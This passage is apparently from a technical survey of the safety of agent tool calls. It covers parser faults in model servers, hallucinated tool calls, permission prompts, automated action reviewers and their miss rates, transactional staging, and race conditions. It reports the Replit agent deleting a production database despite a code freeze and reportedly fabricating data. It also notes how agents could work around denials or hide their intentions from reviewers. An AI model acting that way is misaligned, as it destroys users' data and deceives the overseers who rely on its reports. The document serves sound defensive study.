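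A direct test could give the same monitor two versions of each recorded run, one with marked calls and one with the same calls written as ordinary prose. Any difference in accuracy or timing would come from the marker. A second experiment would have the same model perform the same tasks in each format, because the format can also change what an agent does, as it did for one model in Gurram's study. In that experiment, the monitor's scores could differ between formats just because the agent behaved differently.

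## Faults recorded in serving software, agent logs and incidents

A marker around a tool call only helps if software checks for it in the right place. Developers who use the model server vLLM have reported that models wrote valid calls, with all their markers, that never reached the application. These reports come from ordinary use, so they can reveal faults that no experimenter thought to introduce.

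### Tool calls inside the thinking block

vLLM's usual method sorts a model's output in two passes. A reasoning parser looks for the marker that ends the thinking block. It puts everything before the marker in a reasoning field and everything after it in a content field. A tool parser then looks for calls. According to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, it searches only the content field. NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*, a guide to another model server, describes the same order.

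With this order, the parser ignores the reasoning, so it can't run a call that the model wrote there while still considering whether to make it. But the parser also misses a real call if the model writes it before closing the thinking block.

Suppose the calendar agent reasons that `evt_18` is the later copy and writes a complete call to `delete_event` before closing its reasoning block. The reasoning parser classifies the call as reasoning. The tool parser finds no call in the remaining text, so the application receives an empty list of calls. The duplicate stays on the calendar, and nothing in the response indicates an error.

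In *Fix Qwen3 reasoning tool calls embedded inside think*, a proposed change to vLLM's code, ZenoAFfectionate (2026) reproduced this fault with a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Other users reported similar trouble with Qwen models of up to 397 billion parameters. One wrote that the fault made agent loops fail at random and was delaying a move to Qwen3.5 in production.

jatseng-ai (2026), in *reasoning*, another proposed change, describes the same fault in GLM-5.1, which put calls inside its thinking once the prompt exceeded about 8,000 tokens. vLLM then gave the reason for stopping as a finished answer instead of a tool call. An agent could therefore pass a short test and still stall partway through a long task, as its prompt grows.

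### Moving the call out of the reasoning

ZenoAFfectionate proposed searching the reasoning for complete tool calls and moving them to the content field, where the tool parser would find them. An automated reviewer noticed that the patch put the recovered call ahead of any text the model had written for the user. The parser keeps only the text before the first call, so it would have dropped that text. A user later confirmed the problem and recommended putting the call at the end.

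Another user tried the patch on Qwen3.6 with thinking turned off and reported that clean results rose from about 20% to about 40% in a sample of 20. With thinking off, the model rarely wrote a thinking block, so the patch had few calls to recover. The gain could be larger with thinking on, but the user didn't test that.

GLM-5.1 needed a more complicated repair because vLLM had removed the marker that opens a tool call before passing the text to the parser. The patch by jatseng-ai looked for argument names and values followed by a closing marker, and put an opening marker back in front of them. An automated reviewer warned that the search pattern also captured any reasoning after the call, so the patch would move that reasoning into the reply. The developer closed the proposal the same day without merging it.

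A more serious problem with both patches is that they could run a call the model was only considering. If the calendar agent had written its abandoned plan to delete `evt_18` as a complete call inside its thinking, the patch would have sent that call for execution. This would have deleted the meeting with the room and six acceptances, even if the next sentence of the reasoning rejected the idea.

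The patches check whether a call has the right form, so they could recover a call the model no longer intends to make. The discussion of the Qwen3 patch covers lost text and streaming but not this risk, and neither proposal reports how often models write calls and then abandon them. Without that count, nobody can tell how many unwanted actions a patch would cause for each lost call it recovers.

The two errors also do different amounts of harm, depending on the action. If a parser misses a request to read the calendar, the task stalls, but running an unnecessary read does little harm. With a deletion or a payment, an unwanted action is usually worse than a missed one. A scaffold could avoid guessing by telling the model that it found a call inside the thinking block and asking it to repeat the call outside. Mavrin's scaffold for gpt-oss handles other unclear outputs in much this way.

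### What vLLM adopted

ZenoAFfectionate's patch was still unmerged in late May 2026 and conflicted with newer code. vLLM dealt with the fault differently, by revising its Qwen3 parser to treat the marker that opens a tool call as the end of the reasoning if the model never closes its thinking block. According to the parser's documentation, Qwen3.5 may start a call without closing the block.

This rule doesn't cover the calendar example, in which the model closes the block after the call. In that case, the outcome depends on whether the application requests the response all at once or streams it:

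| Model output | Complete response | Streamed response |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking closes, then a call | Call goes to the tool parser | Call goes to the tool parser |
| Call begins and thinking never closes | Call goes to the tool parser | Call goes to the tool parser |
| Call inside thinking, which closes afterwards | Call stays in the reasoning | Call goes to the tool parser |

The difference arises because the code for complete responses can search the whole output for the end of the thinking block, while the streaming code has to classify each piece of text as it arrives, without access to later text that might close the block. In this version, a setting that developers choose for speed could therefore determine whether the agent deletes `evt_18`.

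The parser also has to handle example calls in the prompt. When it checks whether the reasoning has ended, it ignores an opening marker that has a matching closing marker, on the assumption that a complete pair comes from the prompt's template. The parser therefore needs the surrounding text as well as the marker to identify a call.

By November 2026, vLLM had a newer Qwen3 parser that handles reasoning and calls together. Its grammar also treats an opening call marker as the end of the reasoning. This should recover the calls that the two-pass method lost. But as with ZenoAFfectionate's patch, if the model writes out a call while still reasoning about whether to make it, the application can receive it as a real one.

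vLLM's own statistics would not reveal how often the older method lost calls. Each time a separate tool parser runs, vLLM records whether it found a call. If the reasoning parser has already filed the call as reasoning, the tool parser records that it found none, exactly as it would for a question that needed no tool. To measure the fault, a developer would have to search the reasoning as well.

### Debugging Kimi K2's tool calls

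Serving software can also cause missing tool calls before the model writes anything. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of 4,000 requests on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The model produced 1,286 tool calls on Moonshot's own service, all valid, but only 218 valid calls on vLLM.

Most of the failures occurred because the prompt did not end with the marker that a chat model needs to open its own turn. Kimi's template adds this marker when a particular setting is on. For security, vLLM passed a template only the settings that the template declared by name. Kimi's template accepted this setting without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it without reporting an error. The prompt then ended with the user's message, and the model tended to continue the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply.

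Another fault occurred in conversations where an earlier tool call had no accompanying text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, but Kimi's template was written for a string, so it printed the list's programming syntax into the prompt and confused the model.

The last fault was in the parser, which extracted the tool's name by splitting the call's ID at the full stop. Kimi's calls are supposed to have IDs such as `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`, often because the conversation contained IDs in another system's format. With no full stop to split at, the parser hit an error and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's service avoids this by rewriting old IDs before the model reads them.

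Moonshot corrected the template, and the engineer ran the test again.

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before the fixes | vLLM after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that failed validation | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

The post's text gives slightly different final figures, 971 valid calls and 316 failures. By either set of figures, valid calls more than quadrupled. The share of attempted calls that failed validation also doubled, from 12% to 24%, because the model attempted many more calls and some named unavailable tools. One was an image generator that appeared in the conversation history but not in the current request.

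Moonshot's service uses constrained decoding to prevent the model from naming tools that aren't in the request. vLLM had no equivalent for Kimi at the time. Its current code can build a grammar from the request's tools for models with a suitable parser, but some combinations of settings still leave calls unconstrained.

A developer who tracked only completed requests would have missed the original fault. After the fixes, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed, which the post reports as a success rate of 99.925%. The responses listed for the broken version also add up to 3,997.

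These numbers come from one model on one test set, with a particular version of vLLM. They show that serving software can suppress most of a model's tool calls, but not how common such faults are. They also complicate comparisons between models, because a low tool-call score may reflect a missing marker in the prompt, as it did here, rather than the model's ability.

### Calls based on false assumptions

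A call can also reach the scaffold intact and still fail because it is based on a false assumption, such as that a particular file exists. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in coding agents and called it hallucinated tool use, as distinct from fabricated tool use, in which the agent makes no real call.

Let φ(*a*) be the conditions that an action *a* assumes, and let *s* be the state of the agent's workspace just before the action. A function ψ checks whether a condition *p* is true in that state. The false assumptions are

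*H*(*a*, *s*) = {*p* ∈ φ(*a*) : ψ(*p*, *s*) = false}

and the call counts as hallucinated if this set contains anything. For the calendar agent, a call to delete `evt_81` would count if no such event existed. Deleting `evt_17` when the user meant `evt_18` would not count, because the event exists and the call can run.

Shan and colleagues started from 80,036 public runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software. In its *SWE-rebench dataset*, Nebius describes the collection as part of its work on training data for coding agents. Shan's team kept at most one failed and one successful run for each software issue, which left 4,398 runs with 120,801 calls. Automated rules picked out likely cases from error messages. Two researchers then reviewed each case, and a third settled disagreements.

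There were 9,595 confirmed hallucinated calls, about 8% of the total. The scaffold rejected 4,880 of these, and the other 4,715 failed when they ran.

| What the call got wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Files and folders | 43.3% | Opening a file at a path that doesn't exist |
| Python modules and names | 41.9% | Importing `env` from a module that contains only `Env` |
| Tool arguments and the editor's state | 14.7% | Giving a line number where the tool expects a file name |
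| Software versions | 0.04% | Assuming a version that isn't installed |

Constrained decoding could prevent some errors in tool arguments, but it could not stop an agent from supplying a well-formed path that doesn't exist. All 1,220 calls that broke a tool's schema came from just 101 runs, an average of 12 each, so some agents evidently kept repeating the mistake.

Hallucinated calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Run length explains part of this difference, since failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful runs 16. The per-call rates are closer, at 8.2% and 6.2%.

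Shan and colleagues estimated how many steps and tokens agents used to recover from a failed command, based on 1,606 episodes in which the researchers could identify the command's intended target. In 1,120 of these, the agent eventually ran a corrected version, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30.3%, the agent never did, and it continued for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task. The estimate excludes calls that the scaffold rejected, because agents rarely repeated the same editor command after an error.

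### Checking the assumptions before dispatch

StateMirror, the researchers' detector, checks a call after the agent writes it and before the scaffold runs it. It extracts assumptions from the command or code, such as that a file exists or that a module contains a certain name. It then compares them with the workspace, without changing anything or using a language model. If it can't determine whether an assumption is true, it lets the call through.

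The main test used 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents, and reviewers had labelled 1,401 of them as hallucinated. Precision is the share of flagged calls that were hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated calls that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Median time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 94.0% | 72.2% | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 69.4% | 53.5% | 17.7 seconds |
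| Kimi K3 as judge | 77.1% | 44.5% | 16.8 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 64.0% | 54.2% | 14.5 seconds |

The language models were at a disadvantage because they received a summary of the workspace, while StateMirror could inspect it directly. The comparison is therefore better evidence that checking the workspace helps than that language models are generally weak judges. StateMirror missed 390 calls, mostly because it failed to extract an assumption from the code or command. Its recall was only 53.2% on hallucinated calls from successful runs, partly because more of those errors depended on values and files that appeared only while a program was running.

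Shan and colleagues also report F1, a score that combines precision and recall. StateMirror scored 0.817 and the best judge 0.604. A detector that flagged every action would score about 0.72, because more than half the test actions were hallucinated. Precision is more informative than F1, because frequent false warnings would make an agent waste time correcting good calls.

StateMirror kept that precision in live use. Across 385 software tasks, it checked 3,829 actions and issued 50 warnings, and the agent's next error confirmed 46 of them. When the researchers reran the affected tasks and blocked the flagged calls, the agent's first replacement call worked in 45 of 46 cases.

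The live warnings covered about 1.3% of actions, far below the 8% in the older runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since StateMirror misses some hallucinated calls and the live test used different tasks. Even so, the 8% is a poor estimate for current agents because it comes from a collection of runs made for training, and failures made up four-fifths of the sample.

In a separate test, the researchers replayed 79 runs up to a flagged call and then either let the call run or blocked it. Blocking cut the average time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, but the agent solved 48 tasks either way. For this agent, false assumptions seem to have wasted effort more than they affected success.

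### The Replit database deletion

None of these records covers an agent that makes a valid call that violates its instructions. The best-known example comes from Replit, a platform where users build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, reported that Replit's agent had deleted a database. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

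The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page describes the target as a live production database, the one the actual service used. A code freeze was in force, meaning nobody should change the software, and Lemkin had reportedly repeated this instruction several times. The agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data.

The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that the company was "actively working on a planning/chat-only mode", so Lemkin apparently had no such mode to switch on at the time. No check stopped the agent's command, and the production database executed it.

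As part of Replit's response, Masad said the company had begun automatically separating development databases, which the agent works on, from production databases. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying this would prevent such a deletion "categorically". With the databases separated, an agent that ignores a freeze can still damage the development copy, but its commands shouldn't reach customers' data.

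The planning mode would act earlier, by letting users discuss changes without giving the agent a way to make them. According to The Stack, Masad said that Replit already had backups, which let users restore a whole project with one click after something goes wrong. Of these measures, only the planning mode would use software to enforce an instruction not to make changes yet.

Tom's Hardware reported that the agent said in a reply that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it after the deletion. Establishing the cause would require the agent's full record, including any reasoning it wrote alongside the command and the exact wording of the freeze instruction in its context when it ran the command.

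A single incident can't show how often agents ignore instructions to stop making changes. Replit could estimate the rate for its own agent by finding the logged sessions in which users gave that instruction and calculating the share in which the agent made changes anyway.

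## Tests of approval steps and delayed effects

The simplest check on a tool call is to ask the user before running it. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this by default before it ran commands or changed files. OpenAI's Codex asks less often because it works in a sandbox, an environment that limits what its programs can access. By default it can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands, but it needs approval for anything more, such as using the network.

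Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to accept or reject before it starts work. Replit promised a planning mode after its agent deleted a production database. Approving a plan differs from approving a command because the agent issues the commands later, as separate tool calls, and the plan may describe them only roughly.

### Enforced limits and instructions

Software enforces some limits on these agents, while others depend on the model following instructions. The table draws on OpenAI's Codex user guide *Auto-review* and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

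| Limit | What backs it |
|---|---|
| Codex can edit only certain folders and has no network access by default | The sandbox |
| Codex should follow OpenAI's policy even in Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits | The model's training |
| After a denial, either agent should look for a safer method and not work around the block | An instruction in the context |
| After repeated denials, either agent must stop | A counter in the scaffold |

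An agent that ignores the instruction about workarounds can try another command, but the counter limits how often. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three in a row or 20 in a session. Cartagena and Teixeira found that an unannounced block didn't reduce first attempts, which is a reason to have such a counter as well as the block.

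Both companies now offer a mode in which a model reviews actions instead of the user. The scaffold blocks any call the reviewer denies. But the decision is still a model's judgement, so it can be wrong in a way that a folder limit can't.

### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

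In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

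The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a production database. This is less likely to explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual commands, which suggests that they read plans more closely. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

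Many users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered whole interpreters, such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### Automated approval

Claude Code's automatic mode lets most harmless actions through without review, including reading files and editing files inside the project. A classifier checks the rest in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. The classifier then reasons about the action only if the filter flags it.

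The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's own text or the tools' results. Anthropic left these out so that text from the agent or a malicious web page could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. Adding them also made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In OpenAI's monitoring tests, by contrast, monitors generally did best when they read everything, but the tasks were different too. Anthropic's classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, and an agent's confident explanation may only distract from that.

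This design would have trouble with the calendar agent. The classifier would read the request to cancel the duplicate and the call to delete `evt_18`, but not the calendar entry with the room and six acceptances. It could check that the user had asked for a deletion, but not whether `evt_18` was the duplicate.

Codex's reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports how the reviewer performed at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

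Both companies also measured how many dangerous actions their reviewers caught.

| System | Test set | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 83% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 94.3% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 90.3% |
| Codex | Synthetic attacks through instructions hidden in material the agent read | 99.3% |

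The test sets differ, so these figures don't show which reviewer is better. The last figure covers only running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the extra missed actions too minor to block.

On 10,000 ordinary calls, the Claude Code classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. When it missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared branch's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above the 17% Anthropic reported, partly because file edits inside a project skip the classifier.

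Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Neither reviewer examines everything. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where there is no review.

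### A leak made of harmless calls

A reviewer that approves calls one at a time can also miss harm that no single call reveals. The main example in Cordon, by Chen and colleagues, is an agent that investigates a service failure. It reads application logs that contain an API key, which is a password for software. It runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is a normal part of the job, but the message could pass the key to everyone in the channel.

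For Chen and colleagues, a side effect commits once the runtime can no longer undo it automatically, and commit(*s*, *t*) means that effect *s* passes that point at time *t*. A change to a file commits when the runtime copies it into the real workspace, and a message commits when the runtime sends it. A violation is a commit that the constraints at that moment don't allow:

commit(*s*, *t*) and not Allowed(*s*, *C*ₜ)

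The constraints *C*ₜ combine what the user currently wants, what authority the agent has, and the system's policy. All three can change while the agent works.

Existing defences put their check in one of five places, and each could miss the leak.

| Place | Example | How it could miss the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before planning | Training the model to ignore malicious instructions | Nobody gave a malicious instruction |
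| At dispatch | Permission prompts in Claude Code and Codex | Each call is reasonable on its own |
| During execution | A sandbox | The task requires both the logs and Slack |
| Before release | A filter that looks for secrets in outgoing text | The summary may have encoded or reworded the key |
| After the effect | Audit records and backups | Slack has already delivered the message |

Cordon adds a boundary around the whole task, which Chen and colleagues call a semantic transaction. It has three steps.

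1. **Prepare.** The agent works as usual, but its file changes go into a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent can read those changes, while the real files stay as they were. Outgoing messages wait in the outbox. Cordon also records which results each new result came from.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the recorded links, the waiting changes and messages, and the agent's authority together.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real workspace and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

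For the failing service, the recorded links form a path:

log → summary → Slack message

One of Cordon's rules forbids any path from a secret to a destination that isn't authorized to receive it. Cordon therefore stops the message before anyone reads it, unless the channel is authorized to receive the secret.

The rule applies even if the key no longer appears in the message word for word. That closes the gap in the text filter, but it could also delay a harmless summary because the log it was based on contained a key. The rule also depends on Cordon detecting the secret in the log.

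### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows that used several tools, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model. Plain execution committed a violation in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 before the commit, detected five afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command added data to a file that controls remote access to the computer. Cordon ran the command in the shadow copy, found the change and discarded it. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed.

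The researchers built the workflows from nine places where defences act and five types of risk, including the cross-step risks Cordon was designed to catch. They also wrote the adapted versions of the competing defences. The result is good evidence that Cordon works as designed, but the gap between 14 and 45 may not hold for attacks or mistakes someone else chose.

All 45 workflows contained a violation, so they can't show how often Cordon blocks legitimate work. Tests on harmless tasks give some evidence of this. On a subset of τ-bench, agents solved 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they solved every task with or without Cordon.

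Cordon also undid local changes well. In 15 trials where an agent had made a bad change, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Two common commands in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences because they ignored new files. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 trials but failed where the agent had changed file permissions.

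A rollback can't recall a Slack message that Cordon has already sent. If Cordon crashes while sending a message, it resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Some tools change things through channels that Cordon can't observe. It either blocks these or records that they are outside its protection.

Holding messages back also limits what an agent can do within one transaction. The agent can't ask a colleague a question and act on the reply, because no reply can arrive while the question is in the outbox. An outbox also wouldn't fully solve partial execution. The calendar service would reject the deletion of `evt_26` only after Cordon had released the deletions, and by then the first two events could be gone.

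### When the world changes before the action runs

A checker that waits can gather more evidence, but the delay leaves more time for conditions to change. Security engineers use the term time-of-check to time-of-use for the fault in which a program checks a condition and acts on it after it has stopped being true. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on this fault in agents.

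In *Mind the Gap* (unrelated to Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP*), Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, banking and travel tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. These 56 tasks were vulnerable to a change between the two calls, but such a change didn't necessarily occur in all of them.

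Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector found just 14% of the vulnerable sequences that agents planned. Joining the two calls into one tool worked better because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. With all three defences, the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

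Agents that use web browsers face the same problem within a single step. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. In one test, agents were allowed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The page showed $500 while the agent planned, then changed to $700 before the agent clicked. All ten agents bought tickets they should not have bought.

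Three agents avoided clicking the wrong thing when an advertisement or pop-up moved the page. They named the page element they wanted, while the others gave screen coordinates, which can end up pointing at something else. Naming the element doesn't help with the ticket, because the button stays the same and only the price changes.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one agent. The browser records changes to the page while the model plans, and the scaffold cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. The fault occurred in all 14 cases without the check, but never in ten runs of each case with it. A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference.

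The check took less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. It can stop an agent over a harmless change, such as an advertisement refreshing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report how often it happens.

### Tying an approval to its conditions

An approval that waits for a person can leave a gap of minutes or hours. One remedy is to make the approval valid only for a particular action in a particular state. In simplified form, the approval in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* is a code

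τ = MAC*ₖ*(*a*, π(*z*), *n*)

Here *a* is the exact action, *z* is the state at approval, π selects the parts of the state that matter, and *n* is a number that the system accepts only once. MAC*ₖ* computes a code from these with a secret key *k*. Just before the action would run, trusted software checks the code against the current action and state. If either has changed in a way that matters, the action doesn't run.

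In a test of 10,302 proposed actions, changes after approval made 4,403 invalid. The table gives the share of these that still ran.

| What the software rechecked | Invalid actions that ran |
|---|---|
| Nothing after approval | 100% |
| The action only | 60.5% |
| State and authority only | 39.0% |
| Everything covered by the approval | 0% |

All four versions let every valid action through. On another research group's test suite, however, the full recheck let through 25% of the invalid effects in attacks. That group's own system stopped them all, but it had an advantage because the suite was built around the rules it enforces.

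What the agent does after approval depends on what π includes. In the earlier case, a colleague removes `evt_17` while the deletion of `evt_18` waits for approval. The tested version of π covers details such as who is acting, under which policy and with what authority. None of these has changed, so the agent would delete the only remaining entry. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also ties approval to the state of the task. In its example, a user's approval to pay an invoice becomes invalid when the company blocks the supplier. A calendar version would have to record that the approval depended on there being two entries.

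A related risk is that an approved action runs more than once. *HGC* (2026) issues a single-use permission for each approved action. The software rechecks the approval and uses up the permission immediately before sending the action, so a retry can't make the same payment twice.

### Running calls before the model asks for them

In speculative execution, which *LEAP* also uses, a small model predicts a call and the scaffold runs it before the main model writes it. If the main model then writes the same call, the result is ready. If it doesn't, the scaffold has to make sure the predicted call has no lasting effects.

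Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, do this for coding agents, which often spend minutes waiting for tests. Each predicted call runs in a private copy of the workspace. The main agent receives the result only if it passes four checks:

*V*(reuse) = *V*(action) ∧ *V*(dependencies) ∧ *V*(record) ∧ *V*(effects)

The main agent must have written the same call. The files the call read must still be current, the result must be a complete record of a real run, and any changes must still apply cleanly to the real workspace.

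Suppose the small model predicts that the main agent will request a syntax check on a file, and the scaffold starts the check early. The main agent then edits the file before requesting the check. The early result fails the second test because it describes the old version, so the scaffold discards it and runs the check again.

The system doesn't speculate on actions that it can't reverse or whose effects it can't trace. If it predicted the deletion of `evt_18`, it would wait for the main model's choice, which was `evt_17` in the earlier example. *SPECMEM* (2026) supports this rule with a simulation in which running unsafe calls only when confidence in the prediction was high reduced the harm, but some wrong calls still ran. Refusing to run any call marked as having side effects removed the harm, as long as the marks were correct.

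TomasuLLM ran 1.31 times as fast as an ordinary agent on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and both solved 41.7% of them. Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 decisions on whether to use an early result and found no wrongly accepted results. They also planted 20 hidden faults, such as an outdated file, and TomasuLLM detected all of them. These results cover coding work in a controlled environment, where software can trace nearly everything a command reads.

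The speedup depends on how much of its time an agent spends waiting for tools. Tasks that spent less than 15% of their time in tools ran only 7% faster on average. The predictions also use computing power, and only about 42% of the early calls were usable.

Even a read-only tool call can have an effect that no rollback can undo. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. While preparing an answer, the agent might also search for eviction law and personal loans. It never uses those results, but the search companies have already recorded the queries and could infer that the user is in financial trouble.

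In a test with 30 tasks, another model tried to infer a sensitive fact from the calls that an outside company would receive. It succeeded 44% of the time without speculation and 97% with it. Allowing only calls that read data left the figure at 97%. Replacing sensitive details with general terms before sending reduced it to 53%, and using a local substitute for the outside service reduced it to 42%. TomasuLLM should avoid most of this exposure because it blocks network messages from its private copies, but this also prevents it from saving time with early web searches.

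### Delay, cost and habit

Automatic checks take little time compared with generating text. The browser check adds a twentieth of a second to a step that takes several seconds, and Anthropic says its classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per call. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

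The delay Cordon adds is harder to judge. With every risky action approved, the average workflow took 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 without Cordon. With every risky action rejected, the average was 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped early, which wouldn't happen on safe tasks.

Cordon also relies on people for some decisions. The run that approved everything recorded 45 approvals in 45 workflows. If a user approves the Slack message out of habit, the key leaks despite the staging. Unlike an ordinary prompt, Cordon could show that user the path from the log to the message. Chen and colleagues used fixed approval policies, so they didn't test whether seeing the path would help people decide better.

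The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests saving prompts for the few actions that software can't handle. Reading files needs no prompt, and a sandbox or a recheck can replace the prompt in many other cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did, which is more likely if they get only a few requests a day.
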